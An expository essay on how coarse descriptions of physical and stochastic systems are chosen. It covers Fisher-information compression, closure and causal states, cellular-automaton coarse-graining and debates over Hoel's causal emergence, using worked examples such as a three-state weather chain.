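The renormalization group shows that most microscopic parameters have little effect on large-scale behavior near a fixed point. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured how this happens as observations become coarser. They used the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much the probabilities of the observations change when a model's parameters change slightly. Each eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of parameters, and a large eigenvalue means that the combination is easy to infer from data. Halving an eigenvalue doubles the amount of data needed to infer that combination equally well.

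In their first model, particles hop along a line. Seven parameters give the probabilities that a particle stays where it is or jumps one, two or three sites left or right in one step. All seven are initially 1/7, and every particle starts at the same site. An observer then measures the density of particles at each site, with the same measurement error everywhere.

After one step, the density at each site directly reveals one parameter, so all seven eigenvalues equal 1 and no simpler model would do. After many steps, the eigenvalues spread out. Machta and colleagues derived the rates at which they change when there is no overall drift:

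| What the combination of parameters changes | Eigenvalue grows as | From step 100 to step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of particles | t^(3/2) | 1,000 times larger |
| Average drift | t^(1/2) | 10 times larger |
| Rate of spreading | t^(−1/2) | 10 times smaller |
| Lopsidedness of the distribution | t^(−3/2) | 1,000 times smaller |
| Heaviness of its tails | t^(−5/2) | 100,000 times smaller |

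The standard diffusion equation contains the first three quantities. It can leave out the others because they become so hard to detect. For the same reason, one can predict how particles diffuse in water without knowing the angle between the bonds in a water molecule, and cannot work out that angle by watching the particles diffuse.

Two of the eigenvalues grow because the hopping probabilities act again at every step and their effects accumulate. This growth is consistent with the rule that later states never hold more information about the start than earlier ones do. The effects of a single push at step 0 would not accumulate in this way. For an agent, the table therefore describes the effects of changing a standing rule, such as a thermostat setting, better than those of a single act, such as a puff of air.

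The second model is an Ising magnet of 64 by 64 spins at its critical temperature. Its 13 parameters are a magnetic field and the strengths of couplings between nearby spins. Machta and colleagues made the observations coarser by hiding half the spins in a checkerboard pattern, then half the remaining ones, and so on. They left the underlying magnet unchanged and used simulations to calculate how well an observer could infer the 13 parameters from the visible spins.

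With every spin visible, two eigenvalues were large and the rest were clustered together. The large ones corresponded to the magnetic field and the difference from the critical temperature, and they hardly shrank as more spins were hidden. The others fell steadily. The theory predicts that each round of hiding divides them by 2, 8 or 32, depending on the combination of parameters, and the simulations matched this prediction. Six rounds at the fastest rate would reduce an eigenvalue to about a billionth of its original value.

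This compression differs from averaging the energy in a cell. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes compression of a system's states, which reduces the number of variables to track, from compression of its parameters, which reduces the number of constants that affect the outcome. The diffusion equation has only a few constants, but it describes the density of particles at every point along the line. An agent could therefore have few settings that matter and still need many variables to describe what those settings do.

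### Systems without a gap between fast and slow

Machta and colleagues trace the compression in both of their models to the ratio between the microscopic scale and the scale of observation. Their results would disappear if the observer looked at every step of the hopping particles, or designed experiments to measure one parameter at a time. *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014) states that there is no natural way to measure how different two settings of a model's parameters are until someone specifies which observations to make. Two observers studying the same gas, one with a microscope and one with a thermometer, can correctly rank its parameters in different orders.

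As with the choice of horizon, these differences would matter less if nature always had a wide gap between fast and slow processes. In still air the gap is enormous, but in other systems it is narrower or missing, and some systems have several gaps. Gell-Mann and Hartle mention star clusters, where the matter inside each star reaches local equilibrium far sooner than the cluster settles under gravity. One observer may want to average over the interior of a star, and another over a whole group of stars. In the atmosphere, eddies, clouds and cyclones change over a range of overlapping timescales, so there is no obvious place to separate fast processes from slow ones.

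Machta and colleagues acknowledge that many other sciences lack this separation of scales, but they found the same pattern of a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones in models of radioactive decay, a neural network and chemical signaling inside cells. A few combinations of parameters can therefore dominate a model's predictions even where physicists have no systematic way to derive a simpler model. However, this finding is about models and the data used to fit them, and it doesn't identify slow variables.

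Without a gap between slow and fast timescales, the memory term in the Mori–Zwanzig equation remains. An agent that tracks only the air temperature in a thick-walled room must either remember that temperature over the past several hours or also track the temperature of the walls. In a system with many overlapping timescales, each variable the agent adds may require another, and when it should stop adding them depends on how accurate its predictions need to be and how far ahead it plans.

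## Coarse descriptions that predict their own future

In a room with thick walls, the air temperature clearly reflects how someone used the heater, but an agent that tracks only the air temperature will forecast it poorly. Tracking the wall temperature as well is enough to forecast both.

This property is called closure. A coarse description is closed if the macrostate now predicts the macrostate later as well as the full microstate does. With X for the microstate and Z for the macrostate,

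P(Zₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) = P(Zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ).

Closure, unlike survival, is about whether an agent can use each coarse forecast as the starting point for the next, as it must when planning several steps ahead.

### Two ways to group the weather

Suppose every day in a town is sunny, cloudy or rainy, and tomorrow's weather depends only on today's.

| Today | Sunny tomorrow | Cloudy tomorrow | Rainy tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
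| Sunny | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cloudy | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Rainy | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Someone who cares only about rain can merge sunny and cloudy days into "dry". The chance of rain the next day is 0.2 after either kind of dry day and 0.4 after a rainy day, so the merged record is also a Markov chain. If the merged record is a Markov chain whatever the starting probabilities, the original chain is strongly lumpable for that grouping. This is true exactly when any two microstates in the same group have the same total probability of moving into each group.

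Merging cloudy and rainy days into "dull" fails the test, because the chance of sun tomorrow is 10% after a cloudy day and 40% after a rainy one. If we record only "sunny" or "dull", the chance of sun tomorrow also depends on the days before today, which it doesn't in the original chain. After a sunny day and then a dull one, the chance of sun is 30%. After two dull days it is about 24%, and in a long dull spell it approaches 20%, because the later days of a spell are more likely to be cloudy than rainy. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) note in *Software in the natural world* that most groupings break the Markov property and that lumpability is the exception.

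### Lasting without being closed, and closed without lasting

In the valve-and-puff model, the position of the valve and the direction of the puff are equally closed. Neither bit affects the other, so knowing the full microstate doesn't improve the forecast of either. Closure alone therefore gives an agent no reason to prefer the valve, even though the puff soon loses almost all its information about the action.

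A closed description can also be empty. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, point out that one could put every microstate into a single macrostate and correctly predict that the system will stay in it. A series of coin flips unconnected to anything else is closed too, because no knowledge of the present helps predict the next flip.

Conversely, a trace can last without being closed. Suppose someone may or may not switch on a flashlight whose battery has an unknown charge. Until the battery runs out, the light shows exactly whether they switched it on. But whether it will still be on in an hour depends on the charge, which can't be determined from the light.

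Adding a variable often fixes this, but some materials need a great many. In a spin glass, atoms pull on one another's magnetic directions in conflicting ways, and the material can take geological ages to settle. Shalizi and Moore explain that tracking the probability of each of its many locally stable arrangements removes the memory from the description. This description is closed, but it needs far more variables than the handful that describe a gas.

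### Causal states

Computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield and others have developed since 1989, offers a systematic way to repair a description that isn't closed. It groups histories instead of present states. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

P(future | past) = P(future | past′).

In the town, the record of dry and rainy days has two causal states, because only today's entry matters for predicting later ones. The record of sunny and dull days has infinitely many, one for a sunny day and one for each possible length of the current dull spell. This record is coarser than the original three-state chain, but an observer who sees only this record needs more than three states to predict it as well as possible.

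The causal states always form a Markov chain, even when the record itself does not. *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2026), which reconstructs causal states from the timing of radio bursts from space, lists their advantages: they are unique, they keep all the information that the past contains about the future, and they have the fewest states of any model in which the current state and the next observation determine the next state.

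Shalizi and Moore used causal states to address an old question in physics: whether macrostates belong to the physical system or merely reflect an observer's ignorance. They answered that both are true. An observer starts with variables they can measure and find interesting, and the dynamics determine the causal states of those variables. If past values help predict the future even when the present values are known, the observer has to refine the description. For example, a ferromagnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields applied to it in the past, but adding its present magnetization to the description removes this dependence. The observer should also drop distinctions that don't affect the forecast. The rod-shaped molecules in some liquid crystals are the same at both ends, so there is no point in recording which end is up.

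How often the observer measures also matters. If someone measures the pressure and energy of a liter of gas once a year, one reading doesn't help predict the next, so there is only one causal state.

Shalizi and Moore also compare levels of description by the fraction of the information in the present state that helps predict the future. For a cubic centimeter of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, specifying the internal energy, which fluctuates slightly, takes 33.3 bits. Of these, 28.9 (87%) help predict the energy's future in millisecond steps. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. Only half of these help predict its future even in nanosecond steps, and almost none would in millisecond steps.

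In *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information*, Balduzzi (2011) objected that anyone who measures predictability must first decide what to predict, and he based his own approach on effective information instead. Shalizi and Moore accept that predictability depends on this choice. They say that physicists can describe the same fluid by its local densities or by its overall averages because the two descriptions answer different questions. This limits the survival proposal, because the dynamics can complete a list of variables but someone has to choose the first ones. In the town, predicting rain requires two states, while predicting sun requires all three.

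### Simple outlines of complicated systems

Closed descriptions would have limited use if only simple systems had them. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for them in cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules. Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most of the complex ones are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find the state after a million steps much faster than running all million.

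Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells and turned each block into one coarse cell. A coarse-graining passed their test if running the original rule for N steps and then coarse-graining always gave the same result as coarse-graining first and then running a coarse rule for one step. For blocks of up to four cells, they tried every way of labeling the blocks 0 or 1. They also ran a search that merged two block states and then merged any others that had to be merged for consistency.

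They found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their symmetric counterparts. They did not know whether they had failed to coarse-grain these 16 for a deep reason or for lack of computing power.

The total of 240 includes some nearly empty descriptions. Rule 110, for example, can carry out any computation, so its detailed behavior is irreducible. But it has a coarse-graining in which every cell becomes 0 after one step. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so a coarse cell that is 1 only when its block contains that pattern will be 0 from the first update onward.

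Rule 146 has a more interesting coarse description. Its detailed behavior looks random, but if each block of three cells is replaced by a coarse cell that is 1 only when all three are 1, the coarse cells follow rule 128. Under that rule, a solid run of 1s loses one cell from each end at every step, so a run of 100 full blocks disappears after 50 coarse steps, or 150 original ones. If the cells start out random, however, this description soon becomes uninformative. A block is still full after five coarse steps only if it and the five blocks on each side were full at the start, and the probability of that is about one in 8.6 billion.

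Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a car moves forward whenever the cell ahead is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs and counting the cars in each pair gives a three-state automaton that tracks empty road, moving traffic and jams. This coarse description is useful, and its future can be predicted from its present state alone.

Israeli and Goldenfeld show in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that some coarse-grainings discard details that matter greatly at the microscopic level. In rule 146, a few cells can be changed without changing any coarse cell. The resulting differences may spread without limit, but the coarse future stays exactly the same. These differences are dissipated consequences in the strictest sense, because an observer who sees only the coarse cells will never detect them.

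In the same work, Israeli and Goldenfeld present numerical evidence that almost every cellular automaton can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale, though they could not prove it. Many rules have several coarse-grainings that capture different features. They therefore agreed with Shalizi and Moore that the system determines which descriptions are valid and the observer chooses among them.

### Informational, causal and computational closure

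Rosas and colleagues compare closed descriptions to software. When a program computes c = a + b, the result depends on a and b but not on the motion of individual electrons in the chip. They define this independence in three ways:

- Informational closure: the macrostate's own past predicts its future as well as the microscopic past does.
- Causal closure: grouping microscopic pasts by their forecasts for the macrostate gives the same states as grouping macroscopic pasts by theirs. Every distinction that matters to the macrostate's future is then visible at the macroscopic level.
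- Computational closure: the causal states of the macroscopic process are a coarse-graining of the causal states of the microscopic one.

They proved that informational and causal closure are equivalent. If the macrostate depends only on the present microstate, either one implies computational closure. The record of sunny and dull days has none of these kinds of closure, because its infinitely many causal states cannot be a coarse-graining of three causal states.

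Computational closure does not guarantee the other two. One of their counterexamples is equivalent to a machine that, at each step, displays a stored coin flip and stores a new one to display next. Someone who sees only the display sees a fair coin, which has a single causal state. A single state is a coarse-graining of anything, so the display is computationally closed. But someone who looks inside can predict the next displayed flip with certainty, so the display is not informationally closed.

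A model of gas in two connected chambers has all three kinds of closure. At each step, one of n molecules, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber with probability q. If the left chamber holds z molecules, the count falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend only on z, not on which molecules are where. With 40 molecules, 41 possible counts replace about a trillion arrangements, and setting the present count is enough to control the later one.

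The agent's effect on the count still fades over time. The average difference between the count and n/2 is multiplied by 1 − 2q/n at each step. If all 40 molecules start on the left and q is one half, the average excess falls from 20 molecules to 1.6 after 100 steps, less than the typical random fluctuation of about 3.

Rosas and colleagues also present the energy of an Ising magnet as causally closed, but they assume that rearranging the spins never changes the energy. That assumption fails for an ordinary Ising magnet, where only neighbors interact. A ring of eight spins has the same energy with one spin pointing down as with three adjacent spins pointing down. A single flip can bring the ring to its lowest energy from the first arrangement but not from the second, so the energy alone does not determine the odds of what happens next.

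Noise and constants also pass the test of causal closure, so Rosas and colleagues classify descriptions by their causal states, which puts both in the same trivial, one-state category. They acknowledge that causal states are hard to estimate from data on large systems. The review *Emergence* (2025) finds it unclear how the three closures relate to the idea that emergence involves something new.

### Approximate closure and interventions

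Few real systems are exactly closed. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, measure how far a description falls short of closure by the largest gap between its forecast and the true coarse outcome. For the record of sunny and dull days, the best single forecast after a dull day is a 25% chance of sun, and it is off by 15 percentage points whether the day was cloudy or rainy. Someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Liu and Zhang use closure only as a constraint and also require some further improvement, because a description that collapses everything into one state has no gap.

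An agent also needs the description to stay closed when it acts. Rosas and colleagues note that causal closure guarantees the results of interventions only if the model covers the whole system or, equivalently, its probabilities still hold when someone intervenes. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) likewise argues that a coarse causal model should pass the test under every relevant intervention, not just on the system's past behavior.

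Suppose people in the town learn to seed clouds, which raises the chance of rain after a cloudy day from 0.2 to 0.6 but has no effect after a sunny one. The grouping into dry and rainy days is no longer closed for them, so they have to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones even if they still care only about rain. Whether a description is closed therefore depends on what an agent can do as well as on what it wants to predict.

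Experiments on simulated systems suggest that this matters in practice. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) took ten systems with agreed high-level explanations, deliberately introduced errors into the explanations and tested whether more than thirty measures could detect them. Only measures based on interventions did so reliably, and only if they also intervened on the details that the explanation left out. The experiments did not directly compare the three kinds of closure, but the same problem arises in the town example. Years of weather records from before cloud seeding would support merging sunny and cloudy days, and only seeding on both kinds of day would reveal the mistake.

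## Causal emergence: whether coarse variables are better causes

A closed description predicts its own future as accurately as the microscopic one does. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further and claims that some coarse descriptions contain stronger causal relations than the microscopic descriptions they summarize. He, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced this idea in 2013 and called it causal emergence.

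*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20 °C. The room's temperature was necessary for this reading, but the exact arrangement of molecules in the room was not, because countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading. Similarly, an incoming signal may reliably make a neuron fire, even though random molecular motion makes the exact exchange of ions unpredictable. Grouping many microstates into "20 °C" or "firing" removes that uncertainty.

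If Hoel is right, even an agent with perfect instruments and unlimited memory would have a reason to think in coarse variables.

### Effective information

Hoel originally measured causal strength by effective information. An experimenter sets a system to each of its n states equally often and records the state that follows each time. Effective information is the mutual information between the two:

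EI = I(Xₜ; Xₜ₊₁), with Xₜ set uniformly at random.

A light switch that always works has 1 bit of effective information about its bulb. If the bulb stays dark 20% of the time when the switch is up, this falls to 0.61 bits. A dial with 256 settings, each producing a different brightness, has 8 bits.

Hoel (2017), in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, compares the uniform settings to a randomized trial. Whether a light switch controls a bulb doesn't depend on how often people use the switch, so the measure should ignore frequency of use. Uniform settings also make a system's input variables independent of one another. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, use this independence to separate the effects of each variable alone from those that occur only when several variables act in combination.

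Two things reduce effective information. One is noise, when the same state can lead to several different ones. The other is convergence, when different states lead to the same one. Hoel measures them by determinism and degeneracy:

determinism = 1 − H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ)/log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(Xₜ₊₁)/log₂ n

Determinism is 1 if every state has a single possible successor and 0 if every successor is equally likely. Degeneracy is 0 if the successors are spread evenly over all the states and 1 if every state leads to the same one. Subtracting degeneracy from determinism gives the effectiveness, and

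EI = effectiveness × log₂ n.

Grouping states always lowers log₂ n. Effective information can still rise if the effectiveness increases by a larger factor.

### A chain with four states

Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to each of those three with probability 1/3. If it is in state 4, it stays there.

If the experimenter sets the four states equally often, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four. Its entropy is 2 bits, so the degeneracy is 0. Someone who knows that the system started in state 1, 2 or 3 still has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the next state, while someone who knows it started in state 4 has none. The average is ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so

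EI = 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

We can now group states 1, 2 and 3 into a macrostate A and call state 4 B. Each always leads to itself, so determinism rises from 0.41 to 1 and effective information rises by 0.19 bits to 1 bit. Hoel calls this gain in effective information causal emergence.

The same gain can occur without noise. If states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, the determinism is 1 but the degeneracy is 0.59. The effective information is again 0.81 bits, and grouping again raises it to 1 bit.

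### What an agent can already do at the fine level

The experimenter who gets 0.81 bits sets the system to states 1, 2 and 3 in three quarters of the trials, though all three have the same effect. An agent can instead choose state 1 half the time and state 4 the other half. Anyone who sees the next state can then tell which one it chose, so the agent gets 1 bit without grouping any states.

More generally, if the agent sets state 4 with probability p, the next state carries as much information as a coin that lands heads with probability p. This is 0.81 bits at p = ¼ and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = ½. The fine-level channel capacity is therefore 1 bit, the same as the coarse description's effective information.

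In fact, no grouping in any system can exceed the fine-level capacity. Let M be the macrostate that someone chooses to set, X the microstate this produces, Y the next microstate and Z the macrostate to which Y belongs. These form a Markov chain, M → X → Y → Z, so by the data-processing inequality

I(M;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ C,

where C is the fine-level capacity. The gain from grouping can therefore never be larger than the amount by which uniform settings fall short of C.

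Suppose a longer chain has 1,000 states, of which 999 lead at random to one another and the last leads only to itself. Fine-level effective information is now only 0.011 bits, because the experimenter almost never sets the one state that makes a difference. The two-state description still has 1 bit, so the gain is almost a whole bit, but an agent can control exactly as much as it could in the four-state chain. The gain reflects how many redundant options the fine-level list contains. This redundancy matters to an agent that has to test or consider its options one by one, since it would waste nearly all its effort on duplicates, but the coarse variable has no additional influence.

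Grouping therefore also cannot help where uniform settings already reach capacity. Hoel points out that they do in symmetric systems, where the transition probabilities out of each state are the same set in a different order, and so are those into each state. The valve-and-puff model is symmetric in this sense. Over a single step, its full description has 1.52 bits of effective information, while the valve alone has 0.99. Over 100 steps, both have 0.56 bits, because no trace of the puff remains. The valve alone therefore never has more effective information than the full description, and at best, leaving out the puff loses none.

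An agent may also have far fewer options than the experimenter, since it can rarely put a system into whatever state it likes. Empowerment is the same capacity computed over the actions the agent can actually take.

### Coarse variables as codes

Hoel accepts the limit set by channel capacity and bases his interpretation on it. Sending messages over a noisy line with every available symbol may cause many errors, while using only a few easily distinguished symbols may cause none. Hoel sees a coarse description as a code that uses only those few symbols.

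In the four-state chain, a sender could treat each state as a two-bit symbol and send a 12-bit message in six steps. The receiver would make many errors, because states 1, 2 and 3 can't be told apart after one step. Sending the message with only A and B takes 12 steps, but every bit arrives correctly.

Hoel defines a system's causal capacity as the largest effective information of any causal model of that system. A model may group states, leave some out or hold some conditions fixed. Each choice changes which states the experimenter sets and how often. Allowing more kinds of choice can bring causal capacity closer to channel capacity.

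One of Hoel's examples has eight states. Six of them lead at random to any of the eight, and the other two stay put. If the system is set to each state equally often, the effective information is 0.63 bits. Hoel leaves out the six random states, which raises it to 1 bit. But an agent could also use those six as a third option, sending the system somewhere unpredictable. Grouping them into one macrostate gives 1.21 bits. The channel capacity is 1.25 bits, which an agent reaches by choosing one of the six about 21% of the time. So a state that seems too noisy to be a good cause can still add to what an agent can bring about.

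Hoel suggests that scientists use so many levels of description because they implicitly look for models that use much of a system's causal capacity. This is plausible, and it means an agent can use a good coarse description to decide which interventions are worth distinguishing. But anyone who knows the microscopic transition probabilities could derive the same description, so its value lies in making that knowledge manageable.

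### Aaronson's objection

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that causal emergence comes down to "a normalization issue". In his example, states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, while state 8 stays put. Setting the states at each level equally often gives 0.54 bits at the fine level and 1 bit after grouping the first seven states. But setting the eight microstates equally often means setting the large group seven eighths of the time. Using those proportions at the coarse level also gives 0.54 bits, so the gain disappears. Aaronson added that we should expect this, because anyone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate.

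Hoel (2021), in *A primer on causal emergence*, replied that Aaronson's comparison would make the strength of ordinary causes depend on irrelevant details. To measure how well a light switch controls a bulb, an experimenter would have to count the atomic arrangements that count as "up" and those that count as "down", then weight the two positions by those numbers. No one runs experiments this way, and a randomized medical trial, for example, assigns patients to treatments without weighting each treatment by its number of microscopic forms.

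Hoel's reply is a good reason not to use Aaronson's weights as a general measure of causal strength. But it doesn't restore the claim that the coarse level has more influence, because if we compare the two levels by capacity instead, the coarse description can equal the fine one but never exceed it. Each level's capacity is measured under the settings that suit it best, and the comparison doesn't require counting atoms, since adding duplicate microstates leaves capacity unchanged.

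In the same reply, Hoel said a stronger criticism was that no one had shown effective information to be the one right measure of causation.

Causal emergence also requires some noise or convergence at the fine level. If every microstate leads to its own distinct successor, as in an isolated classical system, the effectiveness is already 1 and grouping cannot raise it. Hoel regards it as an open question whether fundamental physics works this way, and notes that real systems receive noise from outside anyway. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* he adds that a model with no uncertainty would have to span the entire universe, with nobody outside it to intervene. This is a reasonable answer for agents that act on small parts of the world, but it also means the size of the gain depends on where someone draws the system's boundary and how finely they describe its contents.

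### More causation or better explanations?

Joe Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts that effective information measures something useful but doubts that it shows new causal powers. Hoel relies on an interventionist account of causation, in which a cause is something one can change in order to change something else. Dewhurst argues that this account can identify which explanations and interventions work but does not address whether a macrostate has a causal power of its own.

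He also points out that nobody can intervene on a macrostate alone. Heating a room changes the motion of its molecules as well as its temperature. If grouping the molecules' states created additional causal power, there should be some matching change at the microscopic level, but grouping changes only the description.

Dewhurst concludes that causal emergence is explanatory. He compares emergent variables to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "real patterns", regularities that support predictions and can be recorded more efficiently than by listing every detail. Whether a description is more efficient is objective. But Dewhurst also cites Holly Andersen's view that people with different interests or goals can divide the world into different patterns, all of them genuine.

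Explanatory emergence may be enough for choosing an agent's variables. An agent needs to know which interventions reliably lead to which results, and it can use that knowledge whether or not temperature has causal powers beyond those of molecules. Dewhurst suggests that this weaker kind of emergence may provide everything we could want from an account of higher-level causation.

### Interventions with more than one meaning

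Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, raise a problem that matters more to an agent. Hoel defines setting a macrostate as setting each of its microstates equally often and averaging the results. If those microstates have different effects, the average may not match the effect of any of them.

Total cholesterol is a standard example. It combines HDL, which lowers the rate of heart disease, with LDL, which raises it (*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, 2025). "Raise total cholesterol by 20 points" is ambiguous because the effect on heart disease depends on which of the two changes. The essay *but where do the variables of my causal model come from* adds that total cholesterol could still be a good variable for some other disease that depends only on the sum. Whether an intervention is ambiguous depends on which effects one cares about.

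In the published reviews of Eberhardt and Lee's paper, one reviewer was less worried because merging causes whose effects cancel out should reduce effective information, so a search for the highest value would avoid that grouping. This works when the effects are strongly opposed, as with cholesterol, but the search can still merge causes whose effects differ less.

Suppose state 3 of the four-state chain instead has a 10% chance of moving to state 4 and otherwise moves to state 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Fine-level effective information is then 0.73 bits. Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 into A raises it to 0.89 bits, the highest of any grouping. But setting A leads to state 4 with a probability of 10% if the agent happens to produce state 3 and 0 if it produces state 1 or 2, so the average of 3.3% is wrong for all three. If state 4 is a disaster, the agent has good reason to distinguish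 state 3 from states 1 and 2, even though this lowers effective information.

Eberhardt and Lee also show that grouping states and skipping time steps do not always commute, so their order can change the result. In the earlier town with sunny, cloudy and rainy days, grouping cloudy and rainy days as "dull", with equal weight, gives a 25% chance of sun the day after a dull day. Applying the grouped probabilities twice gives a 36% chance of sun two days after a dull day. Following all three kinds of weather for two days and then grouping them gives 34%. Neither figure is right for a particular dull day, since the chance of sun two days later is 22% after a cloudy day and 46% after a rainy one.

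Closed descriptions avoid both problems. If sunny and cloudy days are grouped as "dry", the chance of rain two days after a dry day is 24%, whether that day was sunny or cloudy and whichever calculation one uses. But effective information doesn't measure closure. It is 0.03 bits for the grouping into dry and rainy days and 0.15 bits for the grouping into sunny and dull days, so someone choosing by effective information alone would pick the second grouping, even though its forecasts go wrong.

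### Sufficiency, necessity and a path through scales

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread across Measures of Causation*, addressed the worry that causal emergence might be a quirk of one measure. They examined more than a dozen measures of causation from fields such as philosophy, statistics, psychology and genetics. All of them showed cases of causal emergence, and effective information was the most conservative. The reason, they found, is that most of the measures combine the same two quantities:

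- Sufficiency is the probability that the effect follows the cause, P(e | c).
- Necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when the cause does not occur, 1 − P(e | not c).

In the original four-state chain, state 1 has a sufficiency of only 1/3 for state 2. Its necessity is 7/9, because states 2 and 3 can also lead to state 2. After grouping, A is fully sufficient and fully necessary for A.

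This agreement shows that the pattern is robust, but it doesn't settle Aaronson's objection. The fine-level score is low because the measures rate how well each microstate brings about one exact successor. An agent that only wants to keep the system out of state 4 can guarantee this by setting it to state 1.

Hoel based the 2025 version of his theory on sufficiency and necessity, or on determinism and degeneracy, which generalize them. With determinism and degeneracy, a description's score is its effectiveness, which is effective information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. A description therefore no longer scores higher just because it has more states.

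The theory also no longer looks for a single best scale. Hoel wrote in *I figured out how to engineer emergence* that this feature of the original had bothered him. Instead, one follows a path from the microscopic description to coarser ones, merging states along the way, and credits each step with whatever it adds to the score. For the four-state chain, the path looks like this:

| Description | Effective information | Score | Contribution |
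|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 0.81 bits | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 0.92 bits | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 1 bit | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The microscopic description keeps a share of the causation, whereas in the original theory the winning macroscale replaced it. In one of Hoel's examples, which has eight states, the score rises from 0.66 to 1 when he merges four states with identical effects, and merging more states adds nothing. Hoel therefore argues that closure alone does not amount to emergence, because a valid coarse description may add nothing to the score.

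He also proposes a measure of emergent complexity, the entropy of the contributions along the path. It is high when many scales contribute equally and zero when only one does. He compares two systems that are alike except that one has additional structure at intermediate scales. The system with the additional structure scored 2.07 bits, and the other 1.67.

For the 2025 theory, Hoel kept only coarse descriptions whose behavior matched that of the microscopic description over five steps from every possible starting state. This restriction largely answers Eberhardt and Lee's objections because it excludes groupings such as "dull".

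### Do uniform interventions still matter?

Hoel still recommends setting states uniformly at each scale, but he no longer needs this assumption to find emergence. For example, if we follow Aaronson and set A three quarters of the time in the four-state chain, the coarse and fine descriptions both have 0.81 bits of effective information, but the coarse one still scores higher, at 0.81 compared with 0.41.

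The coarse description scores higher because the theory divides by log₂ n, so the same 0.81 bits are divided by 2 for a description with four states and by 1 for a description with two. The new score does survive a change of weights, as Hoel says, but it is not evidence that the coarse level carries more information about what someone did. The score measures how fully a description uses its states, which is easier when there are fewer of them.

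Sometimes this is an improvement. For example, suppose eight states form two groups of four, and each state leads at random to any member of its own group. Effective information is 1 bit both before and after grouping, so there is no emergence under the original theory. The new score rises from 0.33 to 1 because two states now carry the same effective information as the original eight.

In the valve-and-puff model, however, the new score is higher for a description that gives up real control. Over one step, the full description scores 0.76 and the valve alone scores 0.99, but an agent that ignored the puff would lose 0.53 of the 1.52 bits it could convey. It would gain reliability and lose influence, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the agent wants to do in the next step. Hoel allows for this by suggesting that anyone who needs one detailed model can put the number of states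 back into the calculation. Liu and Zhang note that some other researchers also require macrostates to predict microstates to a chosen accuracy. A strict enough version of this requirement would rule out dropping the puff, since the valve's position gives no information about the puff's direction.

### Searching every possible grouping

A single path leaves out most of the ways to describe a system, since even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) therefore extends the theory to all paths at once. It compares each grouping with every finer description that can be turned into it by merging states, and credits the grouping only with its improvement over the best of those descriptions.

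One of their examples has six states and a microscopic score of 0.63. They compare two groupings that reduce the system by the same amount. A generic grouping lowers the score to 0.13, because it merges states that behave differently and makes the transitions noisier. Grouping the states into well-matched pairs raises the score to 0.84. So although the score tends to favor short lists, merging states carelessly can lower it a great deal.

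Usually, only a few groupings contribute. In one example with five states, one state feeds into the others, two form a cycle and two are endpoints. Only five of the 52 possible groupings contribute positively. The largest contribution comes from the grouping a person would probably choose, which separates the source, the cycle and the endpoints.

Jansma and Hoel also grew networks of 40 states by linking each new state to an existing one. Most of the contributions came from fine descriptions when new states had only a weak tendency to link to well-connected ones, and from coarse descriptions when that tendency was strong. The contributions were most varied and widely spread when the tendency was intermediate.

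They dropped the requirement that a coarse description match the microscopic behavior. They reported that this did not change their results significantly, but did not show the data. Without that requirement, ambiguous groupings can again raise the score. In the altered four-state chain, where state 3 sometimes leads to state 4, grouping the first three states raises the score from 0.37 to 0.89.

Finally, they designed systems in which just one coarse description contributes. In one set of designs, it is one of 877 possible groupings. The designs use loops of states, where the system stays put with probability 0.2 and moves to the next state in the loop with probability 0.8. Merging part of a loop doesn't help, but merging a whole loop into a single state makes its behavior perfectly predictable.

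Suppose such a system has a loop of four states and another of three. The full description scores 0.74, and the description that records only which loop the system is in scores 1. Over one step, though, an agent that could set individual states could convey 2.09 bits, about twice as many as an agent that could choose only the loop. After 100 steps, the position within the loop is unpredictable, and neither agent can convey more than about 1 bit. The emergent variable, which loop the system is in, then carries the surviving information. But the loop description already scores higher after a single step, when the position is still a usable consequence of the agent's choice.

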